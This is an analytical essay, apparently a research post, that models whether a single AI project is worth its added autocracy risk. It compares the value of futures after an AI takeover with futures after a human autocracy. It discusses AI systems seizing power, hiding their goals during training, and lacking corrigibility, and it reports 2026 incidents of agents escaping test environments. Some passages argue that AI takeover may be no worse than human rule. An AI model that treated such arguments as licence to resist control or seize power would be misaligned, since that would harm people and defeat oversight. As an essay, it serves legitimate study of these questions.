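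Few people judge futures that way. Someone might give up comfortable disempowerment for a gamble between the good future and extinction only if the good future had at least a 40% chance. That person values comfortable disempowerment at 0.4. If the calculation uses Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction and assigns no value to the AI's own projects, their v_A is 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.3. At a 90% chance of extinction, it would be 0.04.

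Greenblatt thinks disagreements of this size should not change what people do. In the standard example, this is true even for someone who cares strongly about survival. If human autocracy is worth 0.6, lowering the chance of extinction from 90% to 10% raises the badness ratio, r, from 0.42 to 0.63. Both values are below the break-even of 0.69, so a single project remains the better choice.

### When would an unaligned AI be worth having?

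For anyone who cares about the very long run, then, almost everything depends on w. In an earlier essay, Christiano asked when it would be good for an AI that does not do what we want to control the future. He gives a deliberately far-fetched example of a good successor. Someone simulates the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, then shows that civilisation the real world and gives it control. Its members would have acquired their values much as we did, though they would not be aligned with us.

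Christiano thinks people who welcome AI descendants are imagining something like children, who grow up strange but recognisable and make their own kind of art. He considers it just as accurate to compare AI systems to the companies we create. In that case, an "automated PepsiCo" might spread through the universe, maximising profit or whatever was left of that goal. Such a future might have moral value, but that is not obvious. He does not claim that the company comparison is right either.

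Barnett quotes this passage in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and replies that odd goals do not make a mind worthless. He argues that a person's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, and that fulfilling either could bring satisfaction to someone who matters morally. He reasons mainly from total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise well-being or preference satisfaction, no matter whose it is. On that view, the AI's civilisation would have value if its members were conscious and got what they wanted.

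He gives three reasons to expect that some value would survive an AI takeover. First, consciousness seems to have evolved more than once, since many people think octopuses are conscious and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Second, many theories explain consciousness through information processing that machines could share. Third, developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so even a misaligned system's goals would probably resemble human goals more than random ones.

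Barnett also doubts that humans would do much better than misaligned AI by utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians, and most of the animals people breed are raised for food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend mostly on themselves and their families. The number of conscious minds would then depend on whether such minds were the cheapest way to produce goods, and that would be much the same whether or not the AI was aligned.

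If Barnett is right that the two futures are about equally good, v_A is as high as the average value of a future under human control. With the standard example's autocracy risk for several projects, that average is 0.96, so L_A is only 0.04 and r is 10. Preventing takeovers would then be pointless or worse, whoever did it. Barnett still favours alignment overall because it would benefit people alive now, and human extinction would kill all of them.

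Greenblatt replied that the essay mostly misses what matters to someone who cares about the scale of the long-run future. He expects most future minds to exist for reasons other than economic production, so we could infer little about them from the cheapest way to produce goods. Christiano had made a related point about his own essay. If an AI wants some object that happens to be conscious, the resulting value will probably be small, because nobody is trying to create it. A civilisation that aims at good lives would produce vastly more of them from the same matter.

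That seems to me the weakest joint in Barnett's case.

The watch and paperclip examples show that satisfaction can arise as a by-product of odd goals, which raises w above 0, but they don't indicate how much satisfaction there would be.

Soares, who holds the strongest form of the opposing view, expects that building superintelligence with present methods would by default produce a universe of no value. He thinks a random alien species would do far better with the universe. He believes that machines can be people and hopes for a future full of digital minds and strange new values, so his pessimism does not come from loyalty to the human species. He and Barnett would both welcome unfamiliar minds that lead good lives, so they differ mainly over whether careless training would produce any.

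### What a takeover reveals about the AI

The average AI may have better values than the average AI that takes over, because seizing power against the developers' wishes is evidence that they failed to shape the system as intended. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson says that a takeover mostly shows a failure to instil norms such as not lying and accepting correction, but is also evidence of a failure to instil good values. He allows some chance that the AI would then do nothing of value.

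Invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose developers are equally likely to produce an AI with fairly good values, whose rule would be worth 0.5, or one with alien values, whose rule would be worth 0.05. The first kind takes over 5% of the time and the second 35%, which makes the overall takeover risk 20%. Averaged over the systems developers might build, AI rule would be worth 0.275. But only one takeover in eight would come from the better kind, so v_A is about 0.11.

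Barnett disagrees that a takeover is strong evidence about an AI's values. He notes that evolution and growing up among other people also reward deception. If both kinds of AI in the example took over equally often, v_A would stay at 0.275.

### Putting the published figures on this scale

The most explicit figures come from an exchange between Barnett and Greenblatt on an effective altruism (EA) forum, under Barnett's question *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* On 23 December 2023, Greenblatt wrote that a future under AI systems that had taken over would have perhaps 10–30% of the value of one under human control, and that a future under aliens would have 50–90%. To explain the gap, he described AI systems that read low-quality web text for the equivalent of 100 million years and were then selected in a way that rewarded tricking their overseers. He admitted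 that this description was somewhat worse than what he expected.

Barnett called the ranking bizarre because AI systems, unlike aliens, learn from human data. The next day he gave his own figures, setting the best option at 100%.

| Option | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

In Barnett's estimate, aligned AI loses half its value over a century because he cares most about the people, relationships and values that exist now, and much of that will be gone. Both he and Greenblatt warned against relying on their numbers. Barnett had not thought much about his, and Greenblatt had spent about a day on the question. Greenblatt found it notable that such an important question had received so little work.

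Greenblatt's percentages need converting before they can serve as v_A. He compares AI rule with human control, which includes human autocracies as well as the good future that scores 1. Write f for his fraction. Human control is worth 1 − c(1 − v_H) on average, so:

v_A = f × [1 − c(1 − v_H)]

| Autocracy risk (c) | Value of autocracy (v_H) | Average value of human control | v_A if f is 10% | v_A if f is 30% |
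|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 25% | −1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The conversion hardly matters if autocracy is rare or fairly mild. It matters more to someone who thinks human rulers would be terrible, because a fixed fraction of a worse average is smaller.

The same method turns Barnett's 15% into a v_A of about 0.14. For AI built a century from now, his figures give unaligned AI half the value of aligned AI, which raises v_A to about 0.48, mostly because there is less value left to lose. His 15% also describes unaligned AI in general, so anyone who accepts Davidson's point about takeovers should lower it.

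The standard example's v_A of 0.2 is near the middle of Greenblatt's range and a little above Barnett's near-term figure. With the example's other numbers unchanged, a single project remains the better choice until v_A reaches 0.42, which is well above either man's estimate for AI built soon. Justifying a value that high would take something like Barnett's utilitarian argument, or caring a great deal that people survive even if they have no say in their future.

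## How much value survives a human autocracy

The standard example sets v_H, the value remaining after a human autocracy, at 0.6. This includes the value of everything that follows, including what the ruler's AI does with other planets and galaxies. A ruler who treated everyone kindly could still leave v_H below 1, because a score of 1 requires people to share power as well as live well.

### Why past dictatorships are weak evidence

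Past rulers needed other people, which restrained them and gave them something to fear. On episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson described a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society had turned against it, and the country could not function without those people. Heads of state also depend on officials with some ethical standards, so an aspiring dictator needs a justification that supporters can believe.

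Obedient AI would remove these restraints, but it would also remove a motive for cruelty. 80,000 Hours notes that autocracies repress people partly to keep their leaders in power. A leader whom nobody could overthrow would have no practical reason to torture dissidents, but might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) mentions a case in which repression continued after victory. In 1978, after Pol Pot had consolidated his hold on Cambodia, he reportedly told his followers to purify the party and the army. But he could still fear a coup or an invasion.

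Many rulers in history had a lot of power, but they also had a lot to fear. There is no example of a ruler with total power and no threats, so predictions about one have to come from psychology and from guesses about what people want once they can have anything.

### Whether secure power improves people

In August 2026 Seth Herd and Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, published a debate about how dangerous it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They still disagreed after about ten rounds of exchanging and revising drafts over a month. Both would prefer that nobody build such a system, or that it follow human morality instead of orders.

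Herd accepts that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but he blames this on the competition for power. Monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost their thrones, and their advisers told them what they wanted to hear. He attributes most deaths under dictatorships to incompetence, ignorance and greed. One Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that later output collapsed, and then killed himself. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have accurate information, no rivals and more wealth than anyone could use.

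Herd draws an unusual conclusion from this, that secure power "probably purifies". He thinks people's characters change with their circumstances more than most of us assume, and that safety brings out their better side. The ruler would have centuries to reflect, with an honest adviser of superhuman ability and plenty of critics. Most people also wish others more good than harm, and when generosity requires no sacrifice, a ruler with even a slight preference for other people's welfare could make everyone rich. He expects most rulers to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, a concern for everyone's freedom and well-being, with large resources set aside for their own projects.

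Herd puts the chance of good to very good results at 90–99%, and of very bad ones at 1–10%, if one person holds power for as long as they want. He thinks several rivals with their own AI systems would be much more dangerous, because they would still be competing. He admits that his evidence is thin. His account of Russian serfdom, in which nobles were often greedy but rarely sadistic, rests entirely on what AI models told him.

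Slepnev expects such a future to be terrible for almost everyone. He thinks abuse depends mainly on how large the difference in power is. He cites Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his agents brutalised the Congolese, so his character can't explain the difference in treatment. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence would not need to take anything from anyone. Slepnev's next example is the early United States, which did not need Native Americans' labour and treated them no better. Herd replies that the settlers wanted their land.

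A ruler with whole galaxies to spare would not need land, but Slepnev sees no reason why existing people should get any of it. The ruler could create creatures he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose his ideology on everyone, for instance by forcing gay people into conversion therapy. In the comments, Slepnev added that if people were as good as Herd believes, rich countries would not have so much easily preventable homelessness.

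Leopold's case fits both theories, because he had a large advantage in power and a material motive. The best test would be a case with the same advantage but no material motive, and Herd's closest example is the kindness most people show their children and pets. But people choose their pets, which is close to what Slepnev fears.

### Comfort, advice and selection

Herd argues that a secure ruler would have centuries to improve, but a comfortable person may never try. One reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old whose AI grants every request and who faces no difficulty unless he asks for one. The reader took Herd to be assuming a small, constant chance each day that the ruler asks for help in becoming wiser, which would make the request almost certain over a long enough life. But the ruler might first ask for some other change to his mind that ended his interest in becoming wiser.

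If an autocrat has a 0.1% chance each day of making the wise request and a 0.3% chance of making the ruinous one, the wise request comes first in 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or one in four, cases. A longer life does not improve those odds. Such ruinous requests may become possible, because Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could then choose a certainty that no evidence could shake.

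Herd replied that his case does not require anyone to change, because the average person's present values, combined with great intelligence, would already produce good results. This answers the objection for merely good futures, but near-perfect futures, which he also thinks fairly likely, still depend on the ruler's reflection.

The ruler's AI would also shape that reflection. An AI that valued consistency would point out contradictions in what the ruler said, and perhaps lead him towards Herd's utilitarianism. Another could tell him, just as truthfully, that he would feel more fulfilled as a Confucian or a Scientologist. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only on request, and that the ruler would remember making the request. Slepnev doubts that a ruler would accept an AI that second-guessed him. Herd concedes that powerful people tend to avoid anyone who raises uncomfortable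 questions, and so might order their AI to be sycophantic.

People who seize power are also unlikely to be typical. Forethought expects would-be world dictators to be more sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic than average. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but he agrees that such people are over-represented among the powerful. If 1% of people are sadists and a sadist is ten times as likely as others to win absolute power, about 9% of rulers would be sadists. That is near the top of Herd's range for very bad results.

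This effect could be weaker for a takeover that relies on AI. A commenter on proposals by William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, suggested that such a takeover might reward technical foresight more than political manoeuvring. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race, but doesn't find this argument very persuasive. A project that appointed its leader in an orderly way might also select for better character than a coup would, but this would matter only if that leader became the autocrat.

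### How a kind ruler could lose most of the value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the "Better Futures" series that MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, argues that most of the value we could achieve lies in a narrow range of futures. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely in a world without war or environmental destruction. Such a world could still go badly wrong by treating digital minds, which could outnumber people, as property. It might also settle only one solar system, which would waste almost all the achievable value if more good lives are always better. A ruler could make either mistake without meaning any harm.

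Forethought illustrates the problem with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average of each is 0.5, but the average of the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores 0.034. Small deficiencies also compound. If the future under an autocrat were 20% worse than a shared-power future on each of the five factors, it would keep 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the value. If it were equally good on four factors and 90% worse on the fifth, it would keep 10%.

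These essays measure value against the best future humanity could realistically achieve, a higher standard than the shared-power future that is the baseline for v_H. If a shared-power future were worth 0.10 on MacAskill's scale and an autocracy 0.04, v_H would be 0.4. A low score on his scale also does not imply misery. Most of us would be delighted to live in today's world without any suffering, though it might score very low.

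MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) disputes the view, held by many who read its drafts, that even a dictator would eventually work out what was good and pursue it. If there is an objectively correct morality, it may be so strange that a ruler would learn it and not care, or would prefer not to learn it. If there isn't one, people who reflect from different starting points will reach different conclusions. Two people who both want only to maximise pleasure could still disagree about which experiences are best, so each might see the other's ideal universe as almost worthless. Herd's libertarian utilitarianism would be one of many conclusions people could reach.

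A lone ruler would also face less pressure to reflect on morality. 80,000 Hours argues that when many people have power, some will question accepted morality, and their disagreements will prompt others to question it too. It asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. It acknowledges that a ruler who cared about moral questions might reflect more than a free society would, though from a narrower range of experience.

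### Why the number of rulers matters

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill compared political systems by how many people they represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive adds only about one more. He concluded that avoiding autocracy matters far more for moral diversity than extending a democratic coalition to the whole world.

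Sharing power among more people does not automatically produce more value. Suppose one person in a million would discover the right morality and act on it. A ruler chosen at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being such a person, whereas a hundred million people would include about a hundred of them, and eight billion about 8,000. But if value is proportional to resources, a one-in-a-million chance of controlling everything is worth as much as certain control of a millionth. On that assumption, and without any cooperation between people, autocracy and shared power have the same expected value, so v_H is 1.

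Shared power can preserve more value than autocracy because people with different values can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that wants an ordinary, pleasant utopia and another that wants as much well-being as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Under a lone ruler with either set of values, the other group would have no bargaining power and might get nothing.

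The gains could be larger for goals that many people share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that everyone values, but cares a thousand times as much about their own copies. Acting alone, they would all choose copies. If they all agreed to create civilisations, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for them than one galaxy of copies.

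A ruler with the same tastes who owned all million galaxies would fill them with copies of himself, because no deal could make the civilisations worth more to him. A group of 25 rulers would also choose copies, because agreeing to create civilisations benefits a group's members only if there are more than a thousand of them. If the copies are worth nothing to anyone else, v_H is close to 0.

Forethought gives several reasons for caution. The deal needs a government that can tax everyone, since each owner would prefer to let the others pay. A fragmented world of private owners might therefore do no better than a dictator. Some people may also spend a fixed share of their income on shared goals whatever the price, as many seem to today. They would give the same share as rulers or as citizens, so this consideration alone would put v_H near 1. A ruler might even decide to fund shared goods by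 himself because he thinks his choice is evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose.

Some people object to autocracy regardless of its results. 80,000 Hours notes that on some philosophical views, justice, political participation and a variety of ways of life are valuable in themselves, so losing them makes the future worse even if everyone prospers. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the 80,000 Hours overview, that common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor move her more than the elaborate arguments do. She calls this reasoning woolly, but it is probably close to what most people think.

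### When generosity costs almost nothing

The strongest reason to expect a high v_H is that a ruler of the universe would run out of things to buy for himself. 80,000 Hours expects that AI could create so much wealth that ordinary people would live better than the richest do now, if the ruler allowed it. One commenter on Hadshar's post considers the ruler's limited wants decisive, arguing that people's desire for personal luxuries fades so quickly that anyone deciding what to do with stars and galaxies would be guided mainly by altruism.

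MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that very rich people will spend most of their extra money on whatever they tire of most slowly, but they doubt that this will be altruism. Someone might instead want twice as many copies of himself, twice as many years of bliss or more shrines to his own image. Billionaires, who have already met their basic needs, together own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about a ruler who controls whole galaxies, because billionaires still have plenty of things left to want on Earth.

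Even 6% of the reachable galaxies could be enough, depending on what one values. Nesov thinks we could reach roughly 4 billion galaxies, and 6% of those is 240 million. That is far more than everyone alive would need to live splendidly, so someone who cares mainly about the welfare of existing people and their descendants would lose little except political freedom. Someone who thinks value is proportional to resources would consider the same future 6% as valuable as one with shared power, if the ruler wasted the rest and nothing would be wasted under shared power.

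Bargains between people with different values could also prevent some of the worst results. The commenter on Hadshar's post thinks a few people who care strongly about preventing suffering could persuade the rest, who are mostly indifferent, to give up a little to stop it. However, both sides of a bargain need something to offer, and the subjects of an absolute ruler have nothing. Under autocracy, this argument applies only within a ruling group whose members want different things, or to a ruler who gives without needing anything in return.

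When many groups share power, some can extort others by threatening things they care about. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. A ruler with no rivals would neither make nor face such threats. If threats turn out to be common and hard to prevent, the shared-power future is worth less than it seems, and v_H rises.

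### How long mistakes would last

A few decades of bad rule would hardly affect total long-run value if a good future followed, so most of the case for a low v_H depends on the autocracy being permanent. AI could make that possible. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who preferred to rule through AI could store the original system and reload it to check that its successors still had the same goals.

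A ruler would not need all of this on the first day. He could use ten secure years to make sure of the next twenty, and those twenty to make sure of the next forty. Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than 10,000 years. If he had a 95% chance of keeping power through each period, his chance of keeping it through all ten would be about 60%, and better technology would probably raise the odds each time.

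MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship is unlikely to be full of people who secretly hate the regime, because the ruler could create people who support it. This matters for Herd's estimate, because he counts a future as good when both the people living in it and many thoughtful people alive today would approve of it. A ruler could guarantee the approval of the people living in it by designing them to approve, so only the approval of people alive today would show that the future was good.

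Herd doubts that rulers would bind themselves permanently, because that would limit their own freedom. MacAskill agrees that a dictator might cede power or reconsider his values, but thinks most would want to entrench themselves. Suppose a permanent autocracy is worth 0.4 and one ruler in three hands power back early enough for a good future, worth 1, to follow. Then v_H is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, as in the standard example. If only one ruler in ten does so, v_H is 0.46.

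### What each position implies for v_H

None of these writers gives a figure for v_H, so the table converts their positions into figures using simple assumptions. It leaves out futures worse than extinction, and including them would lower every figure.

MacAskill's figure comes from a change in his own estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives. He once put it below 1% of what it could be. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that trade between values is the most likely route to a great future, and its arguments raised his estimate to 5–10%. If rule by one person would eliminate all of that gain, an autocracy would be worth at most a tenth to a fifth as much as the average future.

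| Position | Assumption used to convert it | v_H |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism outlasts selfish wants (commenter on Hadshar's post) | The ruler spends nearly everything well, and the loss of political freedom costs 0–0.2 | 0.8–1 |
| Herd | 90–99% of rulers produce futures worth 0.5–1, and the rest are worth 0 | 0.45–0.99 |
| Comfort without political power | A person would accept it only in place of a gamble with less than a 60% chance of the good future | 0.6 |
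| MacAskill | Autocracy loses all the gains from trade | At most 0.1–0.2 |
| Slepnev | Four in five autocracies are worth 0, and the rest 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A ruler who gives away 6% | Value is proportional to resources, and shared power would waste none | 0.06 |

With the standard example's other numbers unchanged, a single project is better only if v_H is above about 0.45. Herd's range is almost entirely above this threshold, while MacAskill's and Slepnev's figures are well below it. Someone who thought 0.8 and 0.1 equally likely would have an average of 0.45 and no reason to prefer either arrangement.

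## The badness ratio between the two outcomes

The badness ratio, r, follows directly from the two values just discussed:

r = L_H / L_A = (1 − v_H) / (1 − v_A)

The table shows r for four pairs of values, along with the most autocracy risk a single project could add in return for removing 10 points of takeover risk. In the standard example, a single project adds 14.5 points of autocracy risk, so it is better in the top two rows and worse in the bottom two.

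| Value after AI takeover (v_A) | Value after human autocracy (v_H) | r | Autocracy risk that a 10-point cut in takeover risk justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 80 points |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.25 points |

The top row fits someone who expects an autocrat to look after nearly everyone. The bottom row fits someone who thinks AI systems would be tolerable successors but human rulers would be bad. All four exclude futures worse than extinction.

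Because r compares losses, it can be close to 1 even when one outcome is many times as valuable as the other. Someone who values an autocracy at 0.05 and an AI takeover at 0.001 thinks the autocracy is fifty times as valuable, yet their r is 0.95. If both values lie between 0 and 0.1, r lies between 0.9 and 1.11. A person who expects both outcomes to lose nearly all value can therefore use an r of 1 without settling which ruler would be worse.

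r can be far from 1 only if at least one outcome preserves much of the future's value. The standard example breaks even at an r of 0.69. Even if AI takeover were worth nothing, r would fall below 0.69 only if autocracy were worth more than 0.31 of what a free society could achieve. So anyone who favours a single project on the example's probabilities is assuming that the average autocrat would preserve about a third of that value or more.

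### The case that human rule would be worse

Tom Davidson argued for a high r in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, rough notes from January 2025 that he later revised. He starts with how people and AI systems develop their characters. He argues that human ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it often benefited, so people inherit a strong instinct to do the same. Within a lifetime, culture punishes the cruder kinds of selfishness, but people still benefit from many subtler kinds.

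Developers have more control over what they encourage. A model first learns from internet text, which contains plenty of malice. Developers then reward it for answers that people judge helpful, harmless and honest (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They can watch everything a model does in training and read much of its reasoning, which no parent or court can do with a person. Davidson therefore expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human. He adds that a kind AI might still seek power, since caring about human welfare is a reason to want influence over human affairs.

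Davidson also thinks an AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely competent, which he calls a very big deal. A human ruler might mishandle an exchange of threats with a rival, or develop a technology that destroys civilisation before anyone can defend against it. He concedes that a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid such blunders. The difference in competence therefore counts against human rule only to the extent that rulers would ignore good advice.

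### Comparing those who would seize power

The right comparison is between the people who would seize power and the AI systems that would, because the average person and the average AI would not be in charge. Davidson makes this correction himself and thinks it counts against the AI. We know roughly how human values vary, and most people want happiness, love, games and friendship. We know much less about the values of future AI systems, so even if these are better on average, they may vary far more, and the worst may be far worse.

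This example uses invented numbers to show how the spread matters. Suppose the futures that people would create have an average value of 0.5, and those that AI systems would create average 0.7. Both follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation, which measures spread, is 0.1 for people and 0.3 for AI. If everyone were equally likely to take power, r would be 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67, and human rule would be clearly worse.

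Now suppose that only people and AI systems whose futures would be worth less than 0.4 are ruthless enough to seize power. That cutoff is one standard deviation below the average in both groups, so the worst 16% of each group fall below it. The average value of their futures is about 1.53 standard deviations below the group average, or 0.35 for people and 0.24 for AI systems. The ratio falls to 0.65 / 0.76, or 0.86, so AI takeover becomes the worse outcome even though AI systems are better on average.

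Davidson points out that human values may vary more than this. Doubling the human standard deviation to 0.2 lowers the average for human usurpers to 0.27 and raises r to 0.96.

He then rejects the cutoff as a picture of how AI takeovers would happen. Control helps with almost any goal, so an AI with admirable aims could seek it too. A system refrains from taking control mainly because it is disposed to cooperate, respect the law and accept correction from its developers. Researchers call that last trait corrigibility, and some think it is unnatural for a capable system with goals of its own. If good values are not similarly hard to teach, developers could fail at corrigibility and still succeed with values, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence of bad values.

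In the invented example, this means selecting the least obedient 16% of AI systems instead of the 16% with the worst values. How bad their values are depends on the correlation between obedience and good values, ρ, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always go together:

average value after AI takeover = 0.7 − 0.46ρ

When ρ is 1, the result is again 0.24. When ρ is 0.3, the result is 0.56, and r is about 1.5 if human usurpers stay at 0.35. AI takeover is the worse outcome only if ρ is above roughly 0.77, and nobody has measured ρ for the systems that matter. This comparison favors the AI systems because it assumes they are selected for disobedience, while people are selected for bad values. If people who seize power were also selected mainly for breaking rules, with the same ρ of 0.3, r would be about 1.25.

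Davidson came to lean towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. When Davidson and colleagues released their report on AI-enabled coups in April 2025, the accompanying post repeated that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI takeover. Yet on AXRP that August, he ranked coups second in importance, behind AI takeover. These positions are compatible because importance also depends on probability. With an r of 1.2, AI takeover is the larger expected loss if it is more than 1.2 times as likely as autocracy. Asked about a president who staged a coup with AI systems that later replaced him, Davidson said that whether this was better or worse than the president staying in power would depend on "various philosophical considerations".

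### Whether training makes AI kind

Many readers who replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed its starting premise. One argued that rewards cannot distinguish kind systems from patient ones, since a capable AI could hide its real goals until it had power. The essay's wording moved toward this view, from developers rewarding models only "for being nice" in the original notes to "for appearing nice" in the revised version.

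Two commenters disagreed about what the good behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's model, could prove. One argued that a system that plays a kind character in every relevant situation is kind, and asked for evidence that it would change if it believed it controlled the world. The other replied that the character varies with the system's instructions, and that a future system would be much harder to predict. A third reader pointed out that having just taken over the world is unlike anything in training, so good behaviour in training might not carry over. That objection seems hard to answer by observing current models, because no test can put one in real control of the world.

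Laboratory games give a little evidence about how language models behave at present. One reader collected studies of models playing such games. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, against about 37% for people. In another study, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled into cooperation over many rounds, while groups of GPT-4o agents came to betray each other. These models are several generations old, and as the reader noted, they had nothing to gain or lose. But the difference between the Claude and GPT-4o groups suggests that v_A might depend heavily on which company's system took over.

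Davidson also has doubts about extrapolating from chatbots. He expects developers to train future systems mostly on tasks that software can score automatically, such as programming. This training rewards clear planning, steady progress, careful use of resources and perhaps an aversion to running out of time, but it does little to reward kindness. An AI that took power with these drives might waste much of the universe, though he still expects it to create a lot of value because it would also get some training in helpfulness and honesty. A system built for counselling would get more of that training than one built for logistics.

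The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of their test environments seem to reflect these drives more than malice. In Davidson's terms, the agents failed to be obedient, but their other values may still have been good. The incidents weaken his January 2025 description of AI systems as humble and cooperative, which fits chatbots in conversation better than agents at work.

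The strongest disagreement concerned reinforcement learning. One critic wrote that systems trained this way routinely end up with goals quite different from the intended ones. Davidson had argued that the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI systems both pick up, so an AI's goals would at least make sense to us. Another reader pointed out that these claims are compatible, because an AI can pursue a wrong goal that people still understand, like the image classifier that learned to spot rulers in medical photographs instead of tumours. The critic accepted this, and said that his expectation of stranger goals in more complex systems was only an intuition.

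Developers can also influence what an AI would do with power. In March 2026, Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argued that the character companies give their systems affects both the chance of AI takeover and how good the world would be after one. Davidson suggests training programming agents inside a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how they treat people. If such training raised v_A from 0.2 to 0.5 and left v_H at 0.6, r would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. In the standard example, that alone would make several projects the better choice, because the AI takeovers a single project prevents would be less bad.

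### The takeovers a single project would prevent

A single project prevents only some possible takeovers, so r should use the loss from those rather than an average over all of them. One reader applied this to alignment research, saying that the useful comparison is between worlds where developers only just failed to align AI and worlds where they only just succeeded. A system that narrowly escaped control is more likely to have kept some human values, so preventing its takeover is worth less.

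Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks Davidson's view is correct if alignment turns out to be easy and incorrect if it's hard. He expects heavy use of reinforcement learning to make it hard. In reply to a question from Davidson, he said this affects both how bad a takeover would be and how likely it is.

Suppose 15 of the standard example's 20 points of takeover risk come from cases where alignment is hard, and the other 5 from cases where it is easy. Suppose also that a takeover is worth 0 in the hard cases and 0.7 in the easy ones, while an autocracy is worth 0.5 in both. The badness ratio r is then 0.5 in the hard cases and 1.67 in the easy ones. Averaged over all 20 points, v_A is 0.175 and r is 0.61, which is low enough to justify a single project that removes 10 points of takeover risk.

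But extra care probably does the most good where alignment is easy. If the project removed all 5 points of takeover risk in the easy cases but only 5 of the 15 in the hard ones, the prevented takeovers would have left an average of 0.35. The relevant r would then be 0.77, and having several projects would be better. The case for the project depends on it working in the hard cases, where a few extra months of care might achieve least.

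How bad a human autocracy would be depends on who the autocrat is. One reader thought that rule by people who had stolen a model's weights would typically turn out worse than an AI takeover, because thieves able to break into a large company or the US government have already shown ability and ruthlessness. Where security is good, he expected the people in control of AI to be a much better group. If he is right and a single project would be harder to steal from, having one would raise v_H as well as reduce the number of developers. This has to be weighed against the chance that the project's own leader would seize power.

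Davidson's readers disagreed about the overall balance too. Daniel Kokotajlo thought human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover, though with significant uncertainty. So the same arguments left two careful people on opposite sides of an r of 1. This disagreement matters less than it seems for the choice between one project and several. In the standard example, an r of 0.9 would require a single project to remove about 14 of the 20 points of takeover risk, and an r of 1.2 would require slightly more than 20, which is impossible. A reader who agrees with Kokotajlo would therefore have to think human takeover much better than AI takeover to favour the single project.

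### How moral views move the ratio

People who agree on what would happen after each outcome can still get different ratios because they care about different things. The table gives rough values of the ratio for four positions, based on simple assumptions explained below.

| What the person values | v_A | v_H | r | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive now | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.4 | AI takeover |
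| The total value of the far future | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.89–1.29 | Too close to call |
| Political equality and comfort, equally | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 | AI takeover |
| Political equality alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | Neither |

For someone who mainly wants people alive today to go on living well, AI takeover looks worse than autocracy. The first row uses Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover kills half of humanity, and assumes that an autocracy kills 5% and that survivors' lives score 0.8 in both cases. One of Davidson's critics argued more generally that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that took over would have unpredictable goals, and many possible goals would lead to extinction as a side effect.

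Another reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. The reader argued that conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The critic answered that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, even the desire to see them cower. The reader thought AI companions could satisfy those desires because they would be funnier, friendlier and braver than people. If every autocrat killed either 95% of humanity or nobody, then on the table's assumptions more than half would have to kill 95% before autocracy became as bad as AI takeover.

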